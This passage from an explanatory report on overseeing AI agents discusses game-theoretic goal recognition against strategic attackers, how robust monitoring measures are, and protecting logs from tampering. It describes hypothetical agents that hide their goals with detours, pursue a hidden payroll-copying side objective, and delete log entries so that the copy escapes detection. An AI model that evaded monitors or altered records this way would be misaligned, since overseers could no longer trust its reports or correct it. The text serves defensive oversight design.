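Like most recognition research, the design studies above assume that the agent ignores the observer. An agent trying to avoid recognition may take a longer route, and then a design that separates the shortest plans no longer guarantees anything.

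Ang, Chan and colleagues model this as a game in *Game-theoretic Goal Recognition Models with Applications to Security Domains*. An attacker moves through a network towards one of several targets. The observer knows the possible targets but not which one the attacker is heading for. On each turn, the attacker takes a step while the observer chooses a target to protect, without the attacker seeing the choice. In their tests, the observer gains 10 points and the attacker loses 10 whenever the observer protects the right target. The attacker has to weigh heading straight for the target, which may reveal it early, against taking a long detour, which gives the observer more turns to guess correctly.

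Before the game, the observer can put penalties on some connections, which cost the attacker 10 points to cross. In a small grid with two equally likely targets and three penalties, the results were:

| Design | Observer's expected score |
|---|---|
| No penalties | 30.0 |
| Penalties chosen one at a time | 40.0 |
| Best possible penalties | 43.3 |

Changing the environment therefore still helps against an attacker that takes the changes into account. The score also includes any penalties the attacker incurs and the extra turns it uses to get around them, so better recognition accounts for only part of the improvement.

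The way Ang and colleagues chose the penalties may be more relevant to companies than the scores. They tried choosing all the connections to penalize at once, based on how the attacker moved in the original network. They also tried adding one penalty at a time, working out how the attacker would respond before choosing the next. The step-by-step method consistently did much better, and on 1,000 random grids it came close to the best possible result. A company that adds several controls based on one set of old traces is using the first method, and it would do better to test agents again after each important change.

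It makes sense to plan for a perfectly rational attacker even though present agents are often clumsy, because the observer's strategy in this game guarantees a minimum expected score. If the attacker plays less well, the observer's expected score can only stay the same or rise. The guarantee depends on the model being right about the targets and payoffs. Ang and colleagues consider only observers whose choices depend on the attacker's current position, not its earlier moves, and they leave open whether an observer that remembers more could do better. Their attacker also has a single target, so the game doesn't include an assigned task that gives the attacker a good reason to be where it is.

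The design principles differ in how much they rely on the agent being indifferent to monitoring. Permissions hold up best, because an agent without access to the payroll file can't read it, however carefully it plans. Holds on irreversible steps are also fairly robust, since they apply whatever the agent's earlier steps looked like, although the check before release depends on the quality of the monitor. Declared plans still commit the agent, but the overseer can't assume that the stated reasons are true. The schedule in the corridor test is the most fragile, because it was optimal for a target that didn't care when the observer looked. An overseer facing a strategic agent should make the timing of checks unpredictable, as in the game described by Lisý and colleagues.

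### Protecting the record

All these measures except permissions rely on an accurate record of what the agent did. METR's Rein (2026) argues in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that such records help against an adversarial agent only if the agent can't interfere with them. Rein concludes that overseers should treat an agent's transcripts, reasoning, actions and other outputs as untrusted input (the security term for data that an attacker may have written), and the systems that record and display them as security-critical infrastructure.

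In the office, the file server should therefore keep its own record of who opened the payroll file, in a place where the agent has no permission to write. The agent's own account of its work is still useful, mainly for comparison with that record. If the agent's summary leaves out an access that the server recorded, the omission is itself evidence. The software that shows logs to reviewers needs the same protection, and so do the AI-written summaries that companies use to narrow down their alarms, because a reviewer who reads only the summary depends on it completely.

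Missing log entries can matter more for a hidden side objective than they did in earlier tests, where altered logs reduced a recogniser's score much less than deceptive behaviour did. In those tests, the agent's entire plan led to one goal, so plenty of evidence remained after some was removed. The payroll copy has only two steps of its own. If both are missing from the log, the remaining ten are exactly the steps of a sales report, and no recogniser can detect the copy from the log alone.

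Separate storage and strict access rules cost money and slow engineers down when they investigate ordinary faults. Rein also acknowledges that current AI systems still seem relatively bad at concealing misbehaviour, and that recent incidents left a lot of evidence in reasoning, logs and other data. But a company that delayed these measures for that reason would be relying on the same logs to find out when agents had become better at concealment.
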